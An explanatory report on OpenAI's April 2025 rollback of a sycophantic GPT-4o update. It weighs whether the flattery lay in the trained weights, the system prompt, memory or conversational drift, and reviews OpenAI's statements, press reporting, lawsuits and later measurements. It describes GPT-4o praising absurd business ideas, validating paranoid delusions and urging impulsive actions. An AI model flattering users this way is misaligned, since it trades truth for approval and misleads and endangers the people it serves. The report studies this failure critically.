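# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a fault in the model's trained default

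## What happened in April 2025, and how a trained default differs from drift in conversation

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means giving users pleasing praise, agreement or validation at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI traced the fault to changes in how it had trained the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. On that diagnosis, the model was inclined to flatter from the start of a conversation. A long, friendly conversation can also lead a chatbot to flatter, so a screenshot of a fawning reply may have either cause.

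### The episode

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished on 25 April, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two public explanations. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change to when the model saves memories about a user, and "subtle changes" to the way it responds.

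Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Another user proposed to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift. The model's reply, which the software developer Willison (2025) copied from Reddit to his blog, contained the word "genius" twice. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

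By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older model back first, and paying users were due to follow on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

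OpenAI withdrew the April model, known internally as HH, and went back to the late March model, known as GG.

### How OpenAI makes an update

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict how a given text continues. The weights change during training but not during conversation. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights. HH and GG are two checkpoints of GPT-4o.

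OpenAI's post of 2 May described how it makes a checkpoint. Engineers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever it receives. They then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Separate signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published guidelines, and liked by users. Engineers also decide how much each signal counts, and OpenAI says this balance shapes the model's behaviour at the end of training. A model can therefore learn to flatter users without anyone explicitly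 instructing it to.

OpenAI's teams test many small adjustments one at a time, then combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate the result. Any difference in behaviour between the March and April models could therefore come from any of several adjustments, or from their combination. The signal from users' clicks was one of the adjustments in the April model.

Other training stages besides reinforcement learning can also make a model more or less sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares three model families across their training stages, and its results differ by test. On questions with objective answers, all the base models often switched to a wrong answer to suit the user, and they did so less after supervised fine-tuning. In the SmolLM3 family, however, fine-tuning raised the rate of such switches from 24.5% at the checkpoint just before it to 53.4%. On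 questions of opinion, agreement with the user rose from the base model to the final one in every family. It is therefore easier to show that training changed a model's behaviour than to show which part of the training did so.

### Default and drift

Suppose someone really does want to open the soggy cereal café and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. In one case, the question is the first message of a new chat, and the model calls the idea brilliant. In another, the person first sends twenty friendly messages about quitting a dull job and the courage it takes to start a business, and the model replies in the same tone. When the person then asks about the café, the model calls it brilliant, although it would have listed the obvious problems if asked at the start.

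The praise in the opening reply reflects the trained default, which is how a checkpoint behaves at the start of a conversation because of its weights, before any user has influenced it. The praise after twenty messages is in-context drift, a change in behaviour caused by the content of the conversation while the weights stay the same. The praise can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires putting the same question to the same checkpoint in a fresh chat.

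A model's default behaviour is miscalibrated when it differs from what the developer intended. OpenAI's intention is on record. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy at the time of the update.

The opening message influences a model's first reply. A person who begins by begging for reassurance will get a different reply from one who asks for harsh criticism. A default is therefore a tendency across many opening messages, and a single bad first reply is weak evidence about it.

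Not all writers measure drift from the same starting point. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. This definition works well enough when the model's default matches the specification. When they differ, a model can be far from the specified personality in its first reply, before it has drifted at all. OpenAI's diagnosis of the April model in effect describes such a case. It is safer to measure drift from the checkpoint's own default and to ask separately whether the developer wanted that default.

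### Three layers behind a first reply

Even the first reply a ChatGPT user gets depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, and whatever the product has stored about the user. Only the contribution of the weights is a trained default in the strict sense.

The April episode shows how easily a fault in training can be mistaken for an effect of the system prompt. In the system prompt that accompanied the update, OpenAI told GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe". On Sunday night, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison (2025) published the two prompts side by side and at first thought the old phrase had caused the sycophancy. He later added that OpenAI had ruled this out and had described the new wording as a temporary workaround.

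OpenAI's post of 29 April repeatedly uses the phrase "default personality". The company applies this phrase to the product as a whole, so it does not show whether the fault lay in the system prompt or in post-training. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced a more conversational "default personality" for a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, under the heading of a system-prompt update. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for another later model, describes system prompts as easy to change but less influential on a model's output than post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training).

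Stored memory is the layer that outsiders most easily overlook. ChatGPT can carry notes from earlier chats into a new one, so even when the café question is the first message in a conversation, the model may already have a description of the person asking. A note that this user longs to run a business and takes criticism badly could turn a sober reply into a warm one. OpenAI had worked on memory in the April update. It reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

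Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much such context can increase sycophancy. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with no context, with a student's real conversation history, or with a memory profile distilled from that history. They adapted each request from a Reddit post whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted a response as sycophantic if it did not hint that the writer was at fault.

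| Model | Sycophantic responses with no context | Change with real conversation history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

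A model's default sycophancy and the effect of context on it evidently vary independently. GPT 5.1 was about as sycophantic without context as with a full history. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of the five models without context but the largest rise with a memory profile, so testing only fresh chats would have made it look like the safest model.

These numbers are tentative because they come from only ten scenarios, scored by an AI judge that agreed with human raters on 81.5% of a checked sample. Jain and colleagues also suspect that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the memory profiles, had more effect than the facts in the profiles. The five models tested did not include the April version of GPT-4o.

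### Drift as a measurement

Researchers can look for drift in a model's activations as well as in its words. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and unlike the weights, they change with every word. Researchers can compare the activations behind contrasting kinds of reply to find a direction along which a trait increases or decreases. They can then measure the model's position along that direction at any moment as a single number.

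In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked models' positions through whole conversations along a direction that runs from the ordinary helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts, hermits and bards. Three openly available models each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing help, but all three moved well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI.

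Lu and colleagues then asked what determined a model's position at a given turn. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous turn. This suggests that the model responds mostly to what the user has just written, rather than continuing in the direction it was already moving, and that it drifts in some conversations because the user's messages become steadily more personal or strange.

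This axis does not measure sycophancy. In one of the three models, the traits closest to the default assistant included "supportive" and "generous", and a model could presumably flatter every user while staying at the assistant end. The method still applies to the April case, as does Lu and colleagues' recommendation to treat constructing a good persona and keeping the model in it as separate problems.

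### Why the two faults need different remedies

If the weights cause the model to praise the café owner's weak idea in its first reply, other people who open with a weak idea will get praise too. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and a fault in the default affects even those who ask one question and leave. Fixing the fault requires changing the weights, either by restoring an earlier checkpoint or by training a new one. OpenAI restored an earlier checkpoint within days. For GPT-5, released that August, it trained a new one, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model.

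Drift reaches fewer people than a faulty default does, mostly those who talk at length about particular subjects, but it may harm them more. Restoring an older checkpoint will not help much if that checkpoint also drifts. Remedies for drift act during the conversation. OpenAI added reminders to take a break in long sessions, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting risk that builds up over time. Lu and colleagues tried a more direct method, limiting how far activations could move from the assistant end of their axis. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, without lowering scores on tests of ability. But the method keeps a model near its default, so it would not remove flattery that is part of that default.

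The two faults can occur together, and they probably did in the spring of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March model that the company had just restored. The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A flattering default may also encourage drift. Someone who reads in the first reply that the café is a brilliant idea is likely to write a more excited second message, and the model will respond to that excitement.

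## OpenAI's account of the cause, and the reporting on it

On 29 April OpenAI attributed the fault to a single mistake in training, but on 2 May it gave a less certain explanation, that several changes might have acted together. Both times it blamed its training rather than how people had used the model, which makes this a fault in the trained default. It published no measurements with either explanation, so readers have to judge the diagnosis by OpenAI's wording and by what its employees have since told reporters.

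### The post of 29 April

OpenAI wrote on 29 April that it had adjusted GPT-4o to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It said without hedging that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, and that the model therefore leaned towards supportive but insincere replies.

Short-term feedback here mainly means clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to click right after reading, before they can know how the advice turns out, so a click records how the reply felt. Someone who reads that a soggy cereal café is a brilliant idea may well click thumbs-up, and won't go back to change the rating if the café fails a year later.

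OpenAI's remark about interactions that evolve over time described what it had failed to take into account when it used feedback. By itself, the remark could also mean that ChatGPT became more flattering as a conversation went on, which would be in-context drift. But the remedy OpenAI announced was to collect and use feedback differently, with heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction, which would help if the old measure stopped too early. If OpenAI had thought long conversations caused the problem, it would more likely have promised to test them, and it did not do so in either post. It neither claimed nor ruled out that drift occurred in April 2025.

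Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams had met to find the cause only the day before, on Monday 28 April. OpenAI may have given a confident diagnosis after one day because the mistake was obvious from the training recipe, or because it wanted to publish something quickly. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

### The post of 2 May

Three days later OpenAI gave a longer account. The April update had combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, along with others that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy" when combined.

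One of the changes OpenAI described was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI's post of 29 April attributed the flattery to too much reliance on feedback. In its later account, several changes caused the flattery, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made it worse. People who blame only the thumbs-up button leave out the other changes.

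OpenAI never said what the primary reward signal measures or how much influence it lost. Adding a new signal reduces the older signals' share of the total score, unless engineers raise the older signals' weights to compensate. It is less clear how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal. One guess is that the new data contained kinds of prompt that the primary signal scored poorly.

OpenAI's remark that each change looked beneficial on its own suggests, but does not establish, that the trouble arose only when engineers combined them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it mentioned none at the earlier stage, when engineers tried the changes one by one. A single change could have made the model much more flattering and still have looked good on every measure in use.

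Engineers can settle such questions with an ablation, which means retraining the model without one of the changes and checking whether the fault disappears. Three changes give 2³ = 8 possible models, from one with none of the changes to one with all three. If OpenAI gave all eight the same sycophancy test, it could see how much each change raises the score on its own. If the three separate increases add up to less than the increase in the model with all three changes, the changes reinforced each other, as OpenAI suspected. If the click signal alone produced the full increase, the simpler explanation would be right.

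OpenAI published no ablation. It also didn't disclose how it weighted its reward signals or give any figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. It may have run ablations privately, and it might not have needed to train a new model for each one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. Scoring those versions for sycophancy would have given at least a rough idea of which changes caused it.

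OpenAI's account also leaves it unclear how new the click signal was. On 29 April OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as normal practice. On 2 May it wrote that the April update had introduced the clicks as an additional reward signal. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true if it had earlier used the clicks for another purpose, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning. But if clicks had already influenced the March model, the April fault came from giving them too much weight, and removing the new signal would not make the model neutral.

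### How the fault passed review

OpenAI put each new model through several checks before launch. Offline evaluations ran it on fixed sets of prompts and scored its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Expert testers talked with it to get a feel for its behaviour, which staff called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between paired replies and their patterns of use.

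OpenAI reported that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, and a week later it said this was the wrong decision.

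The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it counted thumbs-ups and training had rewarded the model for earning them. A model that had learned to flatter would pass such a test by flattering. The good result is therefore to be expected if OpenAI's diagnosis is right, but it is only weak support, because users would also have liked a model that had actually improved.

The testers' unease is more informative about where the fault lay, because they noticed something wrong before the general public had used the model. This suggests that the checkpoint already had the fault when it left training. OpenAI did not report how long the testers' conversations were, or whether they had compared opening replies from the old and new models, so we cannot tell from their impressions whether the model flattered users by default or quickly drifted into it.

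Without a sycophancy test, OpenAI also could not compare the April model's score with the March model's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was still developing such tests, while its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In its 2 May post, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

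### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a fuller account of the launch, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

By their account, OpenAI narrowed the many versions of the update to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

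The vibe check went less well. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement of 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Perhaps the team discussed it on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. Otherwise, OpenAI understated the warning it had received. The discrepancy concerns what managers knew, not what caused the fault, but it is a reason to read OpenAI's other carefully worded statements closely.

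The reporting also describes a second way in which users' approval may have shaped the April model. OpenAI's posts described approval as part of training, but according to the employees, it also helped decide which finished candidate the company released. Even if the click signal had contributed nothing and the candidates differed in flattery only by accident, choosing among them by user preference and daily return could still have selected the most flattering one. In both cases the flattery would be in the weights of the chosen checkpoint, so the case for a faulty default is equally strong. The difference matters for the remedy, because a company that removes the click signal but still chooses candidates this way may select for flattery again.

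Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that various teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that, in training the model, they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's first post, but it is unclear how much it adds. The reporters said how many sources they had for the A/B result and the Slack channel, but for this finding they named no source and described no method. The teams may have run an ablation, or they may have picked the most likely cause from a list of changes. The finding may also come from the same people who supplied OpenAI's posts, in which case it would not be independent confirmation.

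### What the March model implies for the diagnosis

GG, the March model that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its own posts, OpenAI called GG more balanced and did not mention that it also flattered users.

OpenAI's account can therefore explain, at most, the step from GG to HH. If the click signal was new in April, it cannot have caused the March model's sycophancy. The claim that the primary reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check also looks too strong, since that signal had evidently not fully done so in March.

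Something earlier must have pushed GPT-4o in the same direction, and later reporting describes one candidate. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, published in February 2026 and drawing on the Wall Street Journal, said that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. The article did not specify which updates. If the March update was among them, users' preferences had already shaped the model through another channel, and the clicks in April added to that influence.

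*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the version OpenAI restored as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November, rather than GG. Comparing the withdrawn model with the November version would take in five months of other changes. GG, the late March version, is more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave both the date and the internal name of that version.

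### Later statements by OpenAI and its staff

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes two OpenAI employees on the cause. Joanne Jang, head of model behaviour, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the update originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour.

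Jang's remark fits both posts. McLaughlin's points to the system prompt, which OpenAI did not list among the causes on 2 May. OpenAI's stopgap change to the prompt suggests that its wording did affect the replies. But an instruction not to flatter can partly offset a fault in the weights, and an instruction to match the user's mood can make one worse, so this effect doesn't show whether the fault originated in the prompt or the weights.

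Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reached a similar diagnosis. The day before the rollback, when OpenAI had not yet published any explanation, he told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals plainly differed from those OpenAI intended. He was comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's Model Spec. His comment shows that an informed observer found a training fault plausible, but it is not evidence about which part of the training went wrong.

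OpenAI returned to the subject in July 2025, when Turley and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were guests on OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). One of them said that OpenAI uses a complicated mix of reward models and had trained the model to answer in ways that would get more thumbs-ups. Such a signal can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". OpenAI had had two months to investigate by then, but this account is close to the one it gave on 2 May and includes no new data.

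In the same conversation, one guest said that only a small fraction of heavy users flagged the problem and that many ordinary users did not notice it. A fault in the default ought to reach everyone, but people who enjoy praise have little reason to report it, and the users in the A/B test had liked HH. The number of people who complained may therefore be far smaller than the number who were flattered.

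### Lawsuits and investigations

Court cases could reveal internal records that OpenAI has not published. So far they appear to have produced more accusations about sycophancy but no training data for the April model.

Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits in November 2025 claimed OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Those claims concern the model's original release in May 2024, almost a year before HH. If the plaintiffs prove them, that would show the sycophancy predates the click signal, which would again limit what the click signal can explain.

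Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's sentence about "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies as an admission. The quotation adds nothing to what OpenAI had already said about the cause, but it shows that the company's public statement was later used against it in a lawsuit.

A complaint filed that June by the Florida Attorney General (2026) makes the bolder claim that sycophancy was a feature OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to draw users into ever deeper conversations. If that were right, the April default would not have been miscalibrated, because the model would have behaved as OpenAI wanted. The passage making this claim relies on a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" around ten times as often as "no". The analysis is evidence of agreeable behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anyone planned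 it.

OpenAI had told its models in writing not to flatter users, and it withdrew HH within days, but it had chosen HH partly because people came back to it. One guest on the podcast said that OpenAI does not optimise for the time people spend with ChatGPT but does care whether they return months later. OpenAI seems to have wanted people to like and revisit ChatGPT without being flattered by it, and not to have checked whether these aims conflicted. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it designs ChatGPT to be agreeable. No court has established these allegations.

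Two proceedings offer a more promising way to get the documents. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order, addresses a petition to coordinate lawsuits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Coordination would let the plaintiffs pursue OpenAI's internal records together. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that lists "model sycophancy" among its subjects, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI replied that it intended to engage constructively. Anything it gives investigators may stay confidential for years.

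### How well each causal claim stands up

Several secondary accounts state OpenAI's explanation more firmly than OpenAI did. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to OpenAI the view that too much training on clicks caused the sycophancy and that this one signal weakened the others. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's sentence about the weakened primary signal directly after its sentence about the clicks, and leaves out the words "we believe in aggregate". A reader would conclude that the clicks were the only cause, but OpenAI had listed them as one of several changes.

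| Causal claim | Who makes it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | OpenAI, 2 May | Stated outright |
| Too much weight on short-term feedback caused the flattery | OpenAI, 29 April; Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Stated outright, then replaced by a hedged account; reported without a named source |
| Several changes tipped the balance together | OpenAI, 2 May | Hedged ("may have") |
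| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | OpenAI, 2 May | Hedged ("we believe") |
| That signal had been holding sycophancy in check | OpenAI, 2 May | Stated outright, but the March model also flattered |
| Users' clicks amplified the shift | OpenAI, 2 May | Hedged ("likely") |
| Users' choices between paired answers shaped GPT-4o | The Decoder | Reported by others, without naming the April update |
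| The system message at launch had unintended effects | McLaughlin, quoted by Georgetown Law | Reported by others; compatible with a fault in the weights |
| Memory made the model more sycophantic across the board | Nobody directly | Unsupported; OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |
| The clicks alone caused the fault | *The User Is Always… a Genius!* | Unsupported by OpenAI's own account |
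| OpenAI intended the flattery | Florida Attorney General | Unsupported for the April update |

OpenAI had an interest in some of these explanations. A badly balanced reward signal is a convenient cause because engineers can rebalance it, which confines the problem to one update. It also draws attention away from the March model and from the company's habit of choosing models by how much people like them and how often they return. The claim that the new signal and the changes made alongside it were to blame should therefore be treated with caution.

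The same interest hardly explains why OpenAI blamed training in the first place. It could have shifted some of the responsibility by pointing to unusual users and very long conversations. Instead it said that it had shipped a flawed model to everyone. It also admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy and had set aside its testers' misgivings, and plaintiffs now quote its words against it. This candour about the review process makes a wholly invented diagnosis unlikely, though it does not prove that OpenAI understood the training process.

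OpenAI's account is therefore fairly close to ground truth on the broad claim that training had left the April checkpoint more sycophantic than its predecessor. The company had both models and the records of how it made them, and its testers had sensed the change before launch. Its explanation of which change caused the increase is an informed hypothesis that only an ablation, or the records of one, could confirm. In May 2025, OpenAI described its assessment as early, and it appears never to have published a final one.

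## What the rollback and the model's public behaviour show

Between 24 and 29 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4o with the April version, then restored the March version. If ChatGPT flattered people more while it ran on the April version and less once the March version returned, the extra flattery came from the April version's weights.

The comparison is useful because little else changed that week. Mostly the same people used ChatGPT before, during and after the update, and they had no obvious reason to start having longer or more emotional conversations on 25 April. A change in users' habits is also unlikely to have caused so many complaints within two days.

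But we can't conclude from the rollback that HH flattered people by default, because a model's weights also affect how readily it drifts into flattery during a conversation. HH might have given sober first replies and started flattering people after three friendly messages, where GG would have taken thirty. Restoring GG would have fixed that too. To tell a more flattering default from faster drift, we need to look at first replies.

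### The system-prompt patch

OpenAI changed the system prompt the night before it began restoring the weights, so differences in the model's behaviour between 26 April and 30 April may reflect both changes.

| Period | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | GG | Old wording, according to outside observers |
| 25 April to the evening of 27 April | HH | Old wording |
| Late on 27 April until the rollback reached each user | HH | New wording |
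| After the rollback | GG | Not stated by OpenAI |

The old wording, which Willison published, included the instruction "Over the course of the conversation, you adapt to the user's tone and preference". This comes close to telling the model to drift toward what the user wants. The new wording began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and told the model to avoid flattery.

The old prompt is still a poor explanation for the outbreak. Willison noted reports that the line about matching the user's vibe had been in the prompt for much longer. If GG had worked under the same instruction without a comparable outcry, the instruction alone was not enough to cause the outbreak. These reports came from people who had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt, but OpenAI also said the line had not caused the fault.

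The prompt may still have made the fault worse, which would reconcile OpenAI's denial with Aidan McLaughlin's remark about its unintended effects.

Testing each model under each prompt would separate the effects of the weights and the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model flatters in 20% of first replies under the old prompt and 15% under the new one, and the updated model in 50% and 35%. The new weights then add 30 percentage points under the old prompt and 20 under the new one, while the prompt change takes 15 points off the updated model and only 5 off the old one. In this example, the weights are the main cause, and the old prompt increases their effect. OpenAI had both models and both prompts but published no such scores.

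OpenAI's actions are weaker evidence. It went ahead with the rollback the day after the patch, although a rollback was slower and gave up the update's other improvements. It probably judged that the patch had not fixed the problem, though bad publicity may also have influenced the decision. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Joanne Jang considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI's post of 29 April still promised to refine both training techniques and system prompts.

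### Memory as a rival explanation

Willison had been "very suspicious" of another part of ChatGPT, the new memory feature that let it draw on a person's earlier conversations. HH might have flattered people because the memory feature gave it information about what they liked to hear. This flattery could appear in the first reply of a new chat and look exactly like a trained default.

Memory alone is an unlikely cause. Stored information builds up over weeks or months, and some users have far more of it than others, so it would not suddenly change ChatGPT's manner for many people at once. OpenAI also did not mention deleting anyone's memories when it restored the earlier version, GG. If memories alone had caused the flattery, it should have continued after the rollback.

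A combination of memory and weights is harder to rule out. The April changes to memory may have trained HH to rely more on what ChatGPT had stored about a person, and restoring GG would have undone that as well. The experiment by Jain and colleagues showed that models differ in how much they rely on such information.

OpenAI did not say how it looked for a broad effect of memory on sycophancy. One way would be to compare first replies from HH and GG separately for users with memory on and users with memory off. If HH's replies were more flattering than GG's by the same margin in both groups, memory would not be needed to explain the difference.

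A later experiment at least shows that GPT-4o could flatter people without any memory of them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports frequent overt praise from GPT-4o in tests run in the ChatGPT app in October 2025. The tests used new accounts and temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not influence later ones. The version tested was later than HH, however.

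### Screenshots and first replies

In the best-known transcript from April 2025, a user pitched selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT reportedly advised investing $30,000. In the reply, which Willison copied from Reddit, ChatGPT praised the product names in the pitch and credited the user with having thought through production, safety, marketing and positioning. This was probably the first reply in the chat, because it reads like an answer to one long, detailed message, and the Reddit post also included the prompt. But the copied text doesn't include the start of the chat or the user's memory settings, so we can't be sure.

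VentureBeat described two more disturbing cases. In one, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and GPT-4o praised the person's clarity and self-trust. In the other, the model gave what a user called an "open endorsement" of ideas related to terrorism. The first user was probably testing the model, and such tests are likely to be short. VentureBeat did not report how many messages came before either reply, and the published accounts of the soggy cereal café don't include this detail either.

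These transcripts show that the flattery happened. A single confirmed first reply from a chat with no stored memory would also show that HH could flatter someone without any build-up.

The screenshots users posted cannot show how often the model gave sycophantic replies. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in a million received an absurd reply in a given week, there would be 500 absurd replies to post. Amused and annoyed users chose what to share, and they had little reason to post sensible advice about a bad business idea. Estimating a rate requires a sample that the complainers did not pick. OpenAI has since published rates of this kind for a different problem. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

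The transcripts also can't show how much more HH flattered users than GG did. More people tried to provoke ChatGPT once mocking it became a pastime, and they had less reason to try after OpenAI announced the rollback. Complaints could therefore have risen and fallen more sharply than the flattery. Some complaints may also have been about flattery that was already present in GG. eWeek traced the problem to the update of 27 March, which fits the New York Times report that GG was sycophantic too.

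VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". If he is right, people notice clumsy flattery and miss the plausible kind. Fewer complaints after the rollback could therefore mean that the model flattered people less, or only that it did so less clumsily.

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could have collected better evidence by pasting the same pitch into twenty temporary chats that weekend, counting the replies that praised it, and repeating the test after the rollback. The developer Tim Duffy had made a sycophancy test called syco-bench by the time VentureBeat wrote about the episode, but the article included no scores for either model. No published comparison of first replies from HH and GG is known.

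### Measurements of GPT-4o and its successors

Researchers have since measured other versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card reports scores, repeated in the table below, for the version current in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback.

OpenAI has also claimed that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The system card scores fell by 64%, slightly less than two-thirds, so the claim presumably rests on another measurement. In the same article, OpenAI said that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model, but a model can follow those policies and still flatter people about their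 business ideas.

Independent researchers also found GPT-5 less sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and speculative theories. Kimi K2, an AI model, played a trusting user for 20 turns, and two research assistants rated each instance of behaviours such as praise in the replies from 1 to 3. The average praise score per turn in the ChatGPT app was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.17 to 2.15 and 0.45 to 1.11, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two assistants often disagreed about what counted as sycophancy (their ratings correlated at only 0.21), but the main results held when an AI judge graded the replies.

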